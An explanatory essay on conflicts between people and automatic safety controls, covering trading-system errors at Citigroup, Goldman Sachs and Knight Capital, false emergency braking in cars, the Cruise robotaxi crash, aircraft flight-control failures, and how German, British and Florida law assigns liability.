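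The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and didn't act on them. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they called other desks and checked the news to find the cause. Another team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

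By then the trader had dealt with the problem. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report that showed a growing $800 million bet against the market, when it should have shown the firm owning about $1.1 billion more than it had sold. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

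### Why Citigroup's limits let the basket through

Citigroup's hard limit for each company's shares was $2 billion. The orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. The London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup gave London the same limit, $4 billion. By then it had cut the limit for each company's shares to $250 million.

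The new basket limit would have stopped this order, but the limit is 69 times the amount the trader meant to sell. A mistaken $3 billion basket could still go through if none of its individual orders broke another limit. The firm has to rely on people reading warnings to catch mistakes below the hard limit.

Orders in a correct basket would have averaged about $166,000, and warnings about value began at $50 million an order, so the trader should have realized from the number of warnings that something was wrong. But people learn to dismiss hundreds of warnings at once when a pop-up lets them do it with one click.

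ESMA suggested that traders retype an order before dismissing a warning. That might not have helped either, because the Citigroup trader had typed the right number in the wrong box. A better test would be to have the trader enter the basket's value in dollars and compare it with a value the software had calculated separately. If the software can't calculate a value, it should probably block the order. Missing price data made the trader's own check misleading and also left blank the warning that might have exposed the mistake.

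Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved more than a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had widened this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and didn't review it for more than two years. The control suspended only eight of the orders. The FCA says a 5% limit would have suspended more and reduced the amount sold.

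The PRA found that equity derivatives traders elsewhere at Citigroup changed a maximum-value limit 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required. They made an average of more than three changes per working day. Under ESMA's standard, a limit that traders can change like this isn't a hard block.

The PRA also criticised the firm for testing its systems one at a time. Each system might work as designed, but nobody had tested a bad order along the whole path from the trader's screen to the exchange to see what would get through.

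### A correct trade that an exchange blocked

Four years earlier, Citigroup had also lost money because a block held. In May 2018 a client wanted to move shareholdings from another bank, including 3,516,027 shares in one company. To do this, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price. The two orders would have cancelled each other out.

The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than €20 million, its limit for a single order. Staff on Citigroup's electronic execution desk noticed the rejected purchase but not the rejected sale, and nobody had told them that the two belonged together. They split the purchase in two and sent it again. The first part, for 2,000,000 shares at any price, reached the closing auction in time, but the second part didn't.

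Citigroup bought about 85% of a normal day's volume in one auction, with no sale to balance it. The price jumped, then fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

The exchange's limit worked as intended, and splitting a large order is a normal way to comply with it. But the limit applied to each order separately, while the trade was safe only if both orders went through together. The staff would have done less harm by leaving both orders blocked, even though the client had good reason to want the trade. Citigroup later changed its software to check orders against each exchange's limits before sending them.

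### Goldman Sachs: staff lifted the block

At Goldman Sachs on 20 August 2013, an automatic block worked until an employee switched it off. The bank had introduced software to match its own offers to trade options with customers' orders. (An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price.) The bank's offers should have stayed on its system until a customer's order matched one of them. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1. Goldman sent about 16,000 of these to the exchanges in less than an hour, before the market's normal opening.

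Goldman's circuit breakers blocked outgoing messages when too many were sent in a short time. They tripped, but staff repeatedly lifted them before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*.

The employee who lifted the blocks worked in "Mission Control", a unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that he believed he had the authority to do so and that no one objected. The SEC found that Goldman hadn't properly communicated its policy on the circuit breakers and that the staff responsible for them didn't fully understand it.

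His decision may have seemed reasonable at the time. This kind of circuit breaker measures how fast messages leave the bank, so a burst of sensible orders can also trigger it. Staff could see the new software as a harmless cause of unusual traffic, although it was also a good reason to suspect a fault.

Suppose that leaving an unnecessary block in place costs $10,000 in lost business, while lifting a necessary one costs $38 million, Goldman's eventual loss. Under the earlier decision rule, he should have lifted the block only if he was more than 38,000,000/38,010,000, or about 99.97%, sure that it was unnecessary. The chance of a fault had to be below about one in 3,800.

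Each time the block came back, a fault became more likely. Suppose 2% of first blocks are due to a fault, a fault always sets the block off again after someone lifts it, and a harmless burst does so 10% of the time. The chance of a fault is then 17% after a second block and 67% after a third. A firm could reasonably let one person lift the first block but require someone else's approval to lift the next.

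Goldman stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began to cancel those it had already sent, but it was too late for many of them. About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening.

The bank might have lost $500 million, or about $330 a contract, but it lost $38 million because exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades under rules for obvious errors. An unnamed source quoted in Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013) said two exchanges run by NYSE Euronext had cancelled roughly 80% of the mistaken contracts traded there.

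Cancelling a trade also affects whoever was on the other side. A trader who had bought an option and then sold shares to balance the risk would have lost the option, but the share sale would have stood.

The SEC also criticised Goldman's price checks, which were far looser before the market opened than during normal hours. Limits similar to the normal ones would have stopped thousands of the $1 orders, and the employee's decision about the circuit breakers would have mattered much less. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

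### Knight Capital: nothing to lift

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, had no automatic block on the part of its system that failed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to late July 2012, when a technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market.

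The eighth server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. So when the eighth server received a customer's order on 1 August with the setting on, it began sending orders to the market and didn't stop.

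Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Over the next 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

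Senior staff noticed almost immediately that positions were building up in an account that Knight used for unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. At the average pace that morning, Knight would have passed it in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy.

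Technical staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, presumably because undoing the latest change is often a sensible repair. Removing it brought Power Peg back into use on those servers too, and more customer orders triggered it.

Knight's system didn't block anything its staff did, including a harmful change to its software. The staff needed a way to stop the orders without first working out what was wrong. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped them, although some customers' real orders would have gone unfilled. The SEC says Knight needed clear guidance for technical staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

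If Knight had disconnected after five minutes, with positions building up at the average pace, it would have held about $740 million in unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. A proportional loss would have been about $51 million. Knight actually lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, the year after the loss.

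An automatic check could have acted in much less than five minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault. Carey recommends this kind of small, separate control for off switches.

Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that desk's system without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

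### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Nobody at Citigroup, Goldman or Knight would have wanted the orders if they had understood them. But the traders who lost positions to automatic deleveraging on 10 and 11 October 2025 knew what they held and wanted to keep it.

Crypto prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened higher tariffs on Chinese goods. Exchanges liquidated the positions of clients who had borrowed to bet on rising prices. Some exchanges, including Hyperliquid, then closed profitable bets on falling prices.

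As with any deleveraging, the exchanges can argue that their rules allowed it and that somebody had to bear the loss. The affected traders also kept a profit on the contracts. A deleveraged client may be entirely right about the market, and the exchange isn't claiming otherwise.

The traders' main complaint is that deleveraging can break a hedge, which is especially dangerous when both positions use borrowed money. Suppose a trader deposits $200,000, buys $1 million of contracts on one coin and shorts $1 million on another. Both coins fall by 30%. The trader loses $300,000 on the first and gains $300,000 on the second, so the deposit is intact. The exchange then closes the profitable short position. If the first coin falls by a further 20% of its original price, the trader loses another $200,000, which is the whole deposit.

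If prices recover instead, the same trader benefits from having closed the short position near the bottom. So whether deleveraging cost a trader money depends on the trader's other holdings and how prices then moved. A trader who hedged to avoid depending on prices could reasonably object in either case.

### Who was right?

The table compares the five cases. "Right" refers to the moment of disagreement, given what the person was trying to do.

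| Case | What the human wanted | What the control did | Which was right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, 2022 | To send what looked like a $58m basket | Blocked more than half of it; the warnings gave way | The control | $48m loss, £61.6m in fines |
| Citigroup, 2018 | To buy and sell the same shares at one price | Rejected both orders | The human about the trade, the control about the size of each order | $2.7m loss |
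| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | To let the orders through | Blocked messages until staff lifted it | The control | $38m loss, $7m penalty |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | To stop the unwanted orders | Nothing, because there was no automatic limit | The human about stopping, but not about the repair | More than $460m loss, $12m penalty |
| Crypto exchanges, 2025 | To keep profitable positions | Closed them | Disputed | Varied with each trader's other positions |

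The control looks good in the two cases where a person overrode it, but these cases are a poor sample. Regulators investigate large losses, so a block that prevents one is unlikely to attract their attention. If Citigroup's London desk had had the New York limit, the software would have cancelled the basket, the trader would have re-entered it correctly, and the public would probably never have heard about the mistake.

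If hard limits stopped 999 of every 1,000 badly mistyped orders and regulators published a case only when one got through, the public record would consist entirely of failures. Published cases are also rare. Knight's was the first that the SEC brought under its market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). Citigroup's was the first in which the PRA took action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), whose barrister advised the PRA.

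The record also omits sensible orders that controls blocked. A client who paid a little more because of a delay may not know why, and a firm has little reason to announce it. Citigroup's 2018 loss became public six years later, in a notice that was mainly about a much bigger mistake.

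## What happens when the machine is wrong to refuse?

False braking is a good place to start looking at how safety systems go wrong, because drivers notice at once when a car brakes on an empty road. American drivers and carmakers have reported tens of thousands of such incidents to the vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA. When a control wrongly blocks a sensible order, by contrast, the public rarely finds out.

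A machine that wrongly refuses an override has often made a false detection, as when a car's software classes a metal bridge as a stopped vehicle. A missed detection can do as much harm if the car may suppress the driver's steering, as UN Regulation No. 157 allows. A system can also apply a sound rule in a situation its designers didn't consider. In 2018, an exchange rejected two balanced orders from Citigroup because it applied its limit to each order separately. Faults are harder to catch when the check depends on the same failed input, as when Citigroup's software lost its price feed in 2022.

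Even an excellent detector will raise false alarms, because it makes so many decisions. Suppose a car drives for 400 hours a year and checks for an imminent collision ten times a second, which comes to 14.4 million checks. If the car needs emergency braking once in ten years, one false alarm in every 144 million checks would make half of its emergency stops false. The designer can require stronger evidence before braking, but then the car will brake later for real obstacles.

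### Braking for nothing

Unrequested braking becomes a refusal if the driver presses the accelerator and the car keeps braking. The table lists NHTSA's main investigations since 2019, with duplicate reports removed.

| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reports of a crash | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2017–18 | 553,860 | 843 | 14 | Nissan offered new software |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Upgraded in April 2024; Honda issued new software for some cars in July 2026 |
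| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Upgraded in January 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2018–19 | 156,376 | 264 | 2 | Upgraded in December 2024 for the 2019 model |
| Daimler heavy trucks, 2017–22 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Upgraded in October 2025 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed without action in June 2026 |

"Upgraded" means that NHTSA began an engineering analysis, which it must do before it can demand a recall (Carrier Management, 2024). On the complaints site CarComplaints, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists the Volkswagen analysis as pending, and *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* does the same for the Insight and Passport.

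Most of the reports of false braking come from the makers' own files. NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019) reports 129 complaints about the Nissan Rogue made to the agency and 750 made to Nissan. For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) gives 106 and 412. A regulator that relied only on complaints sent to it would have missed most of them. When a maker can't or won't answer, the investigation may end. According to The Brake Report, NHTSA had over 20 reports about the Fisker Ocean, an electric car, but closed the case after the bankrupt maker gave incomplete answers.

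Tesla's case is unusual because about 3.7% of the cars have a report, compared with less than 0.2% in every other case, and because none of the reports involves a crash. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) explains that the braking came from cruise control and driver-assistance features that the driver had switched on, not from automatic emergency braking (AEB). A car typically lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds. Publicity probably raised the count, since complaints to the agency rose around a recall, news stories and the opening of the investigation. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and reports fell to 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little danger, but stated that it had not found the cars free of defects.

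The trucks look much worse. According to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), about 7% of their reports involve a crash, compared with under 2% for every car in the table, and one truck report involves a death. Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about 5 mph. But some drivers had reported that their trucks stopped completely in the lane. Truck drivers may not bother to report a brief jolt, which would make the crash rate look higher than it is.

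NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023) describes a test in which one of these trucks braked hard for a steel plate like those that cover trenches in roads. Daimler replied that the plate didn't represent real driving. That defence is weak because road crews do lay such plates, though the details of the test may have been unusual. Some trucks of the same models had another supplier's braking system, Wabco OnGuard, and these had significantly fewer claims, so at least part of the problem seems avoidable.

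Volkswagen and Honda both suggested that some customers didn't understand the limits of automatic emergency braking. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) reports that many Volkswagen owners told the agency that dealers couldn't reproduce the fault or had called the braking normal, and that owners of the Honda CR-V and Accord said the same. The dealers may have been right that the system was working as designed, but a design that makes cars brake for nothing probably needs to change.

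Honda's explanation seems to have shifted. In July 2026, Honda told dealers in its *Product Update* (2026) that "software programming issues" in some Accords and CR-Vs could cause unexpected deceleration. In what appears to be a revised version of that bulletin, for the same models, Honda describes the update as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when or how much the assistance systems slow the car. That spring, a jury had rejected contract claims over the braking but couldn't agree on a claim under California consumer law, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026).

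### Could drivers cancel the braking?

In most of these cars, pressing the accelerator seems to override the system. Nissan traced its false braking to unusual places, such as certain railway crossings and metal overpasses. In its *2017-2018 Rogue and Rogue Sport Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Update Notification Letter* (2019), it assured dealers that the driver "can always override" the system this way. Nissan also told dealers that it later upgraded the fix to a voluntary service campaign that reprogrammed the radar. Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator too, and their cars didn't come to a complete stop.

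The evidence for Honda is weaker. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11579196*, one owner of a 2024 CR-V reports keeping the car from stopping in the middle of a junction by pressing the accelerator. Another writes in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11687065* that there is "nothing the driver can do". Nobody has verified either account, and NHTSA's investigation does not cover the 2024 model. The accounts may differ because the drivers pressed the pedal differently, or because the second driver had no time to press it.

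Time is the main limit on a driver's ability to override mistaken braking by pressing the accelerator. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² loses 32 km/h in one second, and most drivers take at least that long to react to something unexpected. The override can therefore keep the car from stopping in the road, but it can't prevent the first jolt.

NHTSA was still asking how the override works in Daimler's trucks nearly three years after it opened its investigation. *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) asks which driver inputs cancel the braking, how far the pedal must travel, and whether the driver must fully release it first. The last question matters because a truck driver on an open road usually has a foot on the accelerator already. If the system ignores the pedal until the driver lifts off, pressing harder does nothing. That requirement makes sense in a car with pedal-error control, but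 on a motorway with a truck close behind, it delays a driver who is right to override the braking.

Owners who no longer trust the system can sometimes turn it off. Miami Herald (2026) notes that Honda's has a button for this, though some owners in the lawsuit said they had stopped driving their cars altogether. The American standard FMVSS 127 will forbid such buttons on new cars. This makes false braking more serious, because an owner whose car brakes at the same bridge every morning will be able to override it only with the accelerator. The standard does include track tests for false braking, including one with a steel trench plate.

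### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, crossed a San Francisco junction beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road ahead against the signal, throwing her into the robotaxi's lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

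The robotaxi hit the woman at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again. Its software had classed the crash as a side impact, and the programmed response was to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition. The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It might have continued for 30 metres, but her trapped body made a wheel spin, and the car slowed to a stop when it detected that it was no longer moving properly. She survived with severe injuries.

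This case belongs here because the car did further harm by following a safety routine, although nobody was trying to override it. The car had no driver or passengers, and remote staff connected only when it was already pulling over. Pulling over after a minor side impact is usually sensible, since other traffic might hit a car that stays in its lane.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found three causes in its technical investigation. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. Exponent found no hardware or software that had broken down. The car's body blocked the view of its laser sensors, but a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her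 legs but never identified them as part of a person.

The car had reason to stay still even without detecting her underneath it. With the invented losses used earlier, it should have moved only if the chance of a person underneath was below about 5%. The chance was surely higher than that, because the car had tracked a pedestrian ahead until a fraction of a second before the impact and then lost her.

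Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again. Staff were connected within five seconds of the impact and saw on video that the car had thrown a pedestrian onto its bonnet. A pause of perhaps ten seconds would therefore have been enough, and would have briefly delayed traffic on a city street. Koopman also points out that a minimal risk condition, despite its name, need not be the least dangerous option. The robotaxi was arguably safer where it had first stopped.

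Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed their software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one. But a safety routine that causes harm is hard to correct if regulators don't learn what it did, and Cruise sent NHTSA a report that left out the dragging. The company later admitted that the report was false, under an agreement with the Justice Department that deferred its prosecution. According to a law firm's review that Cruise published, the company had played or tried to play a video of the dragging in meetings with regulators the day after the crash, but its staff didn't point the dragging out. The review found that the evidence didn't establish an intent to deceive regulators in those meetings.

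### Limits in the cockpit

Aviation has the best-documented conflicts between people and automatic limits. On Airbus's computer-controlled jets, pilots normally can't bank beyond 67 degrees however far they move the stick. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel starts to resist at about 35 degrees, but a pilot can bank further by pushing harder. Boeing's approach protects better when the computer is wrong, though it protects less against pilot error.

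On 7 October 2008, the flight computers on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, twice pitched the plane's nose down off Western Australia. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 report traced the dives to one of three units that take measurements, including the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The unit sent false spikes, which got through a rare gap in the flight computers' filtering, and the computers acted to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first this had no apparent effect. Airbus redesigned the filtering.

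Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air seemed too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air pilots repeatedly brought the nose back up but MCAS kept pushing it down, and that Boeing's pilot manuals didn't describe the system. The Ethiopian crew stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to reverse the system's adjustments by hand.

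The American aviation regulator approved a redesign of MCAS in November 2020. The system now compares two sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

### Safeguards and their costs

Comparing sensors prevents many false alarms, but it can also make real dangers easier to miss. Suppose a car's radar and camera each miss 5% of real obstacles, independently of each other. If the car brakes only when both detect something, it misses almost 10%. If either one is enough, it misses 0.25%, but it also brakes for every false detection by either sensor. With a third such sensor and a majority vote, it would miss about 0.7% and ignore most false detections, but it would need more hardware. Tesla instead dropped radar in mid-2021 and relied on cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some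 of the company's complaint data was consistent with that change. Extra sensors don't stop every fault either. Flight 72 had three units, and the fault got through the software that combined them.

The designer also has to choose what happens when the sensors disagree. Switching MCAS off makes sense because pilots can fly the aircraft without it, but a trading control that has lost its price feed should probably block the order.

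A false alarm does less damage if the machine can't act with full force or for long. Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes at 9 m/s² for no reason, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If the first car brakes to a standstill, the second needs a gap of about 42 metres to avoid hitting it. If the braking lasts only one second, 14 metres is enough. This may explain why the Tesla reports include no crashes while the truck reports, some of which describe full stops, include 24.

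However, one second of braking takes only 32 km/h off the car's speed. If the obstacle is real and the driver does nothing, the car hits it at 68 km/h. A car that brakes gently at first and harder as the evidence gets stronger loses less protection than one with a fixed time limit. It still loses some, because it brakes gently while it is moving fastest and covering the most ground.

People also need a way to end the machine's intervention regardless of its software's output. The accelerator does this in the Nissan, as did the switches that cut power to the 737's trim motor. But people can also use such a control when they are wrong, as when a driver confuses the pedals. The control must also work early enough to help, which the switches did not do for the Ethiopian crew.

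In a driverless car or a trading system, the control that ends an intervention may halt everything, which can itself be dangerous. Suppose a car stops on a level crossing while a train is 400 metres away and approaching at 120 km/h. The train will arrive in 12 seconds and, braking at 0.7 m/s², needs about 800 metres to stop. The car needs just over 3 seconds to clear the rails, so someone has almost 9 seconds to decide to move it. That is enough time for a driver with an accelerator, but it may not be for a passenger who has to reach remote staff first. Nissan's cars sometimes braked at railway crossings with no obstacle ahead, so a false alarm can easily stop a car in a dangerous place.

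Stopping a trading system partway through a hedge creates the same difficulty. Suppose an algorithm has bought $50 million of shares and sold $20 million of futures to hedge them. If someone then uses the kill switch, the other $30 million is left unhedged, and a 2% fall in the market will cost the firm $600,000. A better stop would block only the orders that add risk and let the remaining futures sales go ahead. But the software would then have to identify which orders reduce risk, and a fault may have corrupted the information it needs to do that. Knight Capital's router kept trading because it didn't register that its customers' orders were complete.

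A firm or carmaker can provide two kinds of stop. The first would let a trading system finish its hedge, or a car clear the rails, before stopping. The second would halt everything at once if the first didn't work, and should depend on as little software as possible. Having both requires extra training, and someone in a hurry may choose the wrong one.

The machine should tell people when it has refused their input. Otherwise they will probably try the same thing again. The Lion Air pilots kept correcting the nose without knowing that MCAS existed. If a truck ignores the accelerator until the driver releases it, a driver who doesn't know this will press harder.

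Reading messages takes attention, though. Flight 72's crew faced a stream of warnings, many of them false, and Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click. A driver at 100 km/h who spends two seconds reading a message travels 56 metres. The car should give a brief signal at once, such as a tone or a push from the pedal, and record the details for later. A dealer could then tell the owner what the car had braked for, which would be more useful than calling the braking normal.

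Sometimes a second person can authorise an exception, as risk managers do for blocked orders under the European trading rules. This takes staff time. If a firm's controls block 200 orders a day and each takes three minutes to check, that is ten hours of work, and a busy manager may start approving orders without reading them. A second person who sees only what the first one saw may make the same mistake. The machine must also be able to wait safely for the answer. The Cruise car could have waited because it had already stopped, but Flight 72's captain had a few seconds, too little time for anyone else to give him permission to pull up.

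## Who answers for the harm?

In an earlier example, a driver swerves towards a van to avoid a man climbing out of a broken-down car. Her own car's sensors have missed him. Suppose the driver is Anna, who has borrowed her brother's car and is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway while its lane-keeping system drives. The software blocks her steering, and the car hits the man and then the broken-down car, badly injuring him and Anna.

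The table gives the likely position under three legal systems.

| | Germany | Britain, once its 2024 Act is fully in force | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's easiest claim | Against Anna's brother, without proving fault | Against the car's insurer, without proving fault | Against the maker, if he can prove a defect |
| Anna's liability | Liable unless she shows that she wasn't at fault | Immune from most driving offences | Liable if she was careless |
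| Anna's own injuries | Probably no claim without proving fault or a defect | Claim against the insurer | Claim against the maker, if she can prove a defect |

### Germany: the keeper pays first

Under § 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*), a vehicle's keeper must compensate anyone the vehicle injures in operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The keeper is roughly the person who runs the vehicle and bears its costs. Force majeure is the only excuse, and software that overlooks a pedestrian wouldn't qualify. The injured man can therefore claim from Anna's brother, in practice from the brother's insurer, without knowing how the car works.

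The Act normally caps this liability for deaths and injuries at €5 million per accident, but the cap rises to €10 million if the use of an automated driving function caused the harm. If the claims exceed the cap, everyone's payment shrinks in proportion. If the man loses €8 million and someone in the broken-down car loses €4 million, they receive about €6.7 million and €3.3 million under the higher cap, and half as much under the lower one. This gives them a strong interest in showing that the system was driving.

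Anna counts as the driver because she switched the system on, even though she wasn't steering. Under § 18 a driver is liable too, but can avoid liability by showing that she wasn't at fault. The Act let her turn her attention away from the road as long as she could take over when the car asked, or when the need was obvious. She did try to take over, and a record of her suppressed steering would probably clear her. Without one, she has to explain why the car drove straight into a man while she was at the wheel.

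Anna is in a worse position over her own injuries. § 8 denies the no-fault claim to anyone who was operating the vehicle, and a teaching sheet from Universität Augsburg applies this to the driver in particular. If this covers a driver whose car was driving itself, a passenger beside Anna could claim from her brother under § 7, but Anna would have to prove that someone was at fault or that the car was defective.

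A claim against the maker would raise a conflict between § 1a and Regulation No. 157. § 1a requires that the driver can override or deactivate the system "at any time", and the maker must give a binding declaration that the car complies. Regulation No. 157 allows exceptions for both overriding and deactivation. Anna could argue that the declaration was false. The maker could reply that § 1a also refers to international rules for such systems, so German lawmakers must have accepted the exceptions in those rules. That is a reasonable defence of the car's approval, but it is weaker against a driver who relied on the declaration.

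A driverless taxi has no driver who could be liable under § 18, so the operating company normally pays as keeper. It must also make sure that someone carries out the technical supervisor's duties. The Act exempts vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h from no-fault liability, but not driverless ones operating autonomously. A company that carries passengers commercially can't use its terms and conditions to exclude or limit this liability for their deaths or injuries.

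### Britain: the insurer pays first

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every self-driving car that the government authorises to have a company, usually the maker, that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

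The immunity doesn't protect someone who ignores a transition demand until the time to respond has run out, and it covers only a person who isn't controlling the car. Anna's steering had no effect, so it would be odd to say she was controlling the car, though a prosecutor might argue that she took control when she turned the wheel.

Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the people injured, including the person in the driving seat. Anna would therefore have the claim she probably lacks in Germany. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker, so the injured people are paid before the two companies, which can afford engineers, argue about the software. The insurer can reduce a payment if the injured person was partly to blame, as the man may have been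 for stepping into a live lane.

Most of this isn't available yet. The 2024 Act became law that May but needs detailed regulations before it can take full effect. In 2025 the government said it aimed to complete them in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Until the government recognises a car like Anna's as self-driving, the law treats her as an ordinary driver, and the man would have to prove that she was careless or that the car was defective.

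### The United States: was the design defective?

In Florida, the injured man could sue both Anna and her brother, who owns the car, because the state holds owners liable for the negligence of people who borrow their cars. Both claims would probably fail if the swerve she attempted would have missed him, leaving the car's maker as the remaining party to sue.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) describes two tests that Florida courts use for defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using that alternative made the product unsafe. Courts judge the design by what was known when the maker built the product.

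The consumer test favours the injured man, since most people expect a car to turn when they turn the wheel. The test of alternative designs is harder to predict. Suppose the car's rule prevents 100 crashes for every 5 it causes, and the man's lawyers propose a design that gives way if the driver keeps steering, which would prevent 97 and cause 1. The present rule prevents a net 95 crashes and the alternative 96. A jury would have to choose between two sets of engineers' estimates, and an error of two crashes could change which design comes out ahead.

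He could also argue that the maker should have warned drivers. The Chamber says Florida law doesn't require warnings about obvious dangers, such as looking for a phone while driving. The danger that a car may not respond to its steering wheel is much less obvious.

### When the car gave way

Tesla lost a case over a crash in which the driver's input did take effect. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph (100 km/h) while reaching for a dropped phone. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on, but he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode its control of speed. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside a parked SUV.

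On 1 August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and returned a $243 million verdict against it, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. If the two compensation sums are Tesla's 33% share, the full loss was about $129 million.

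The plaintiffs said the car lacked a geographical limit that would have kept Autopilot from working on that road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The braking would have helped only if it had continued despite McGee's foot on the accelerator, so on this point the plaintiffs were in effect asking for a car that overrides its driver.

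The Chamber's brief, which supports Tesla, says that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It argues that a driver who is steering and accelerating wouldn't expect the car to take back control, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false braking. The investigations of false braking in other cars suggest that this is a real problem. But neither the camera nor the geographical limit would cause false braking, so it isn't an argument against them.

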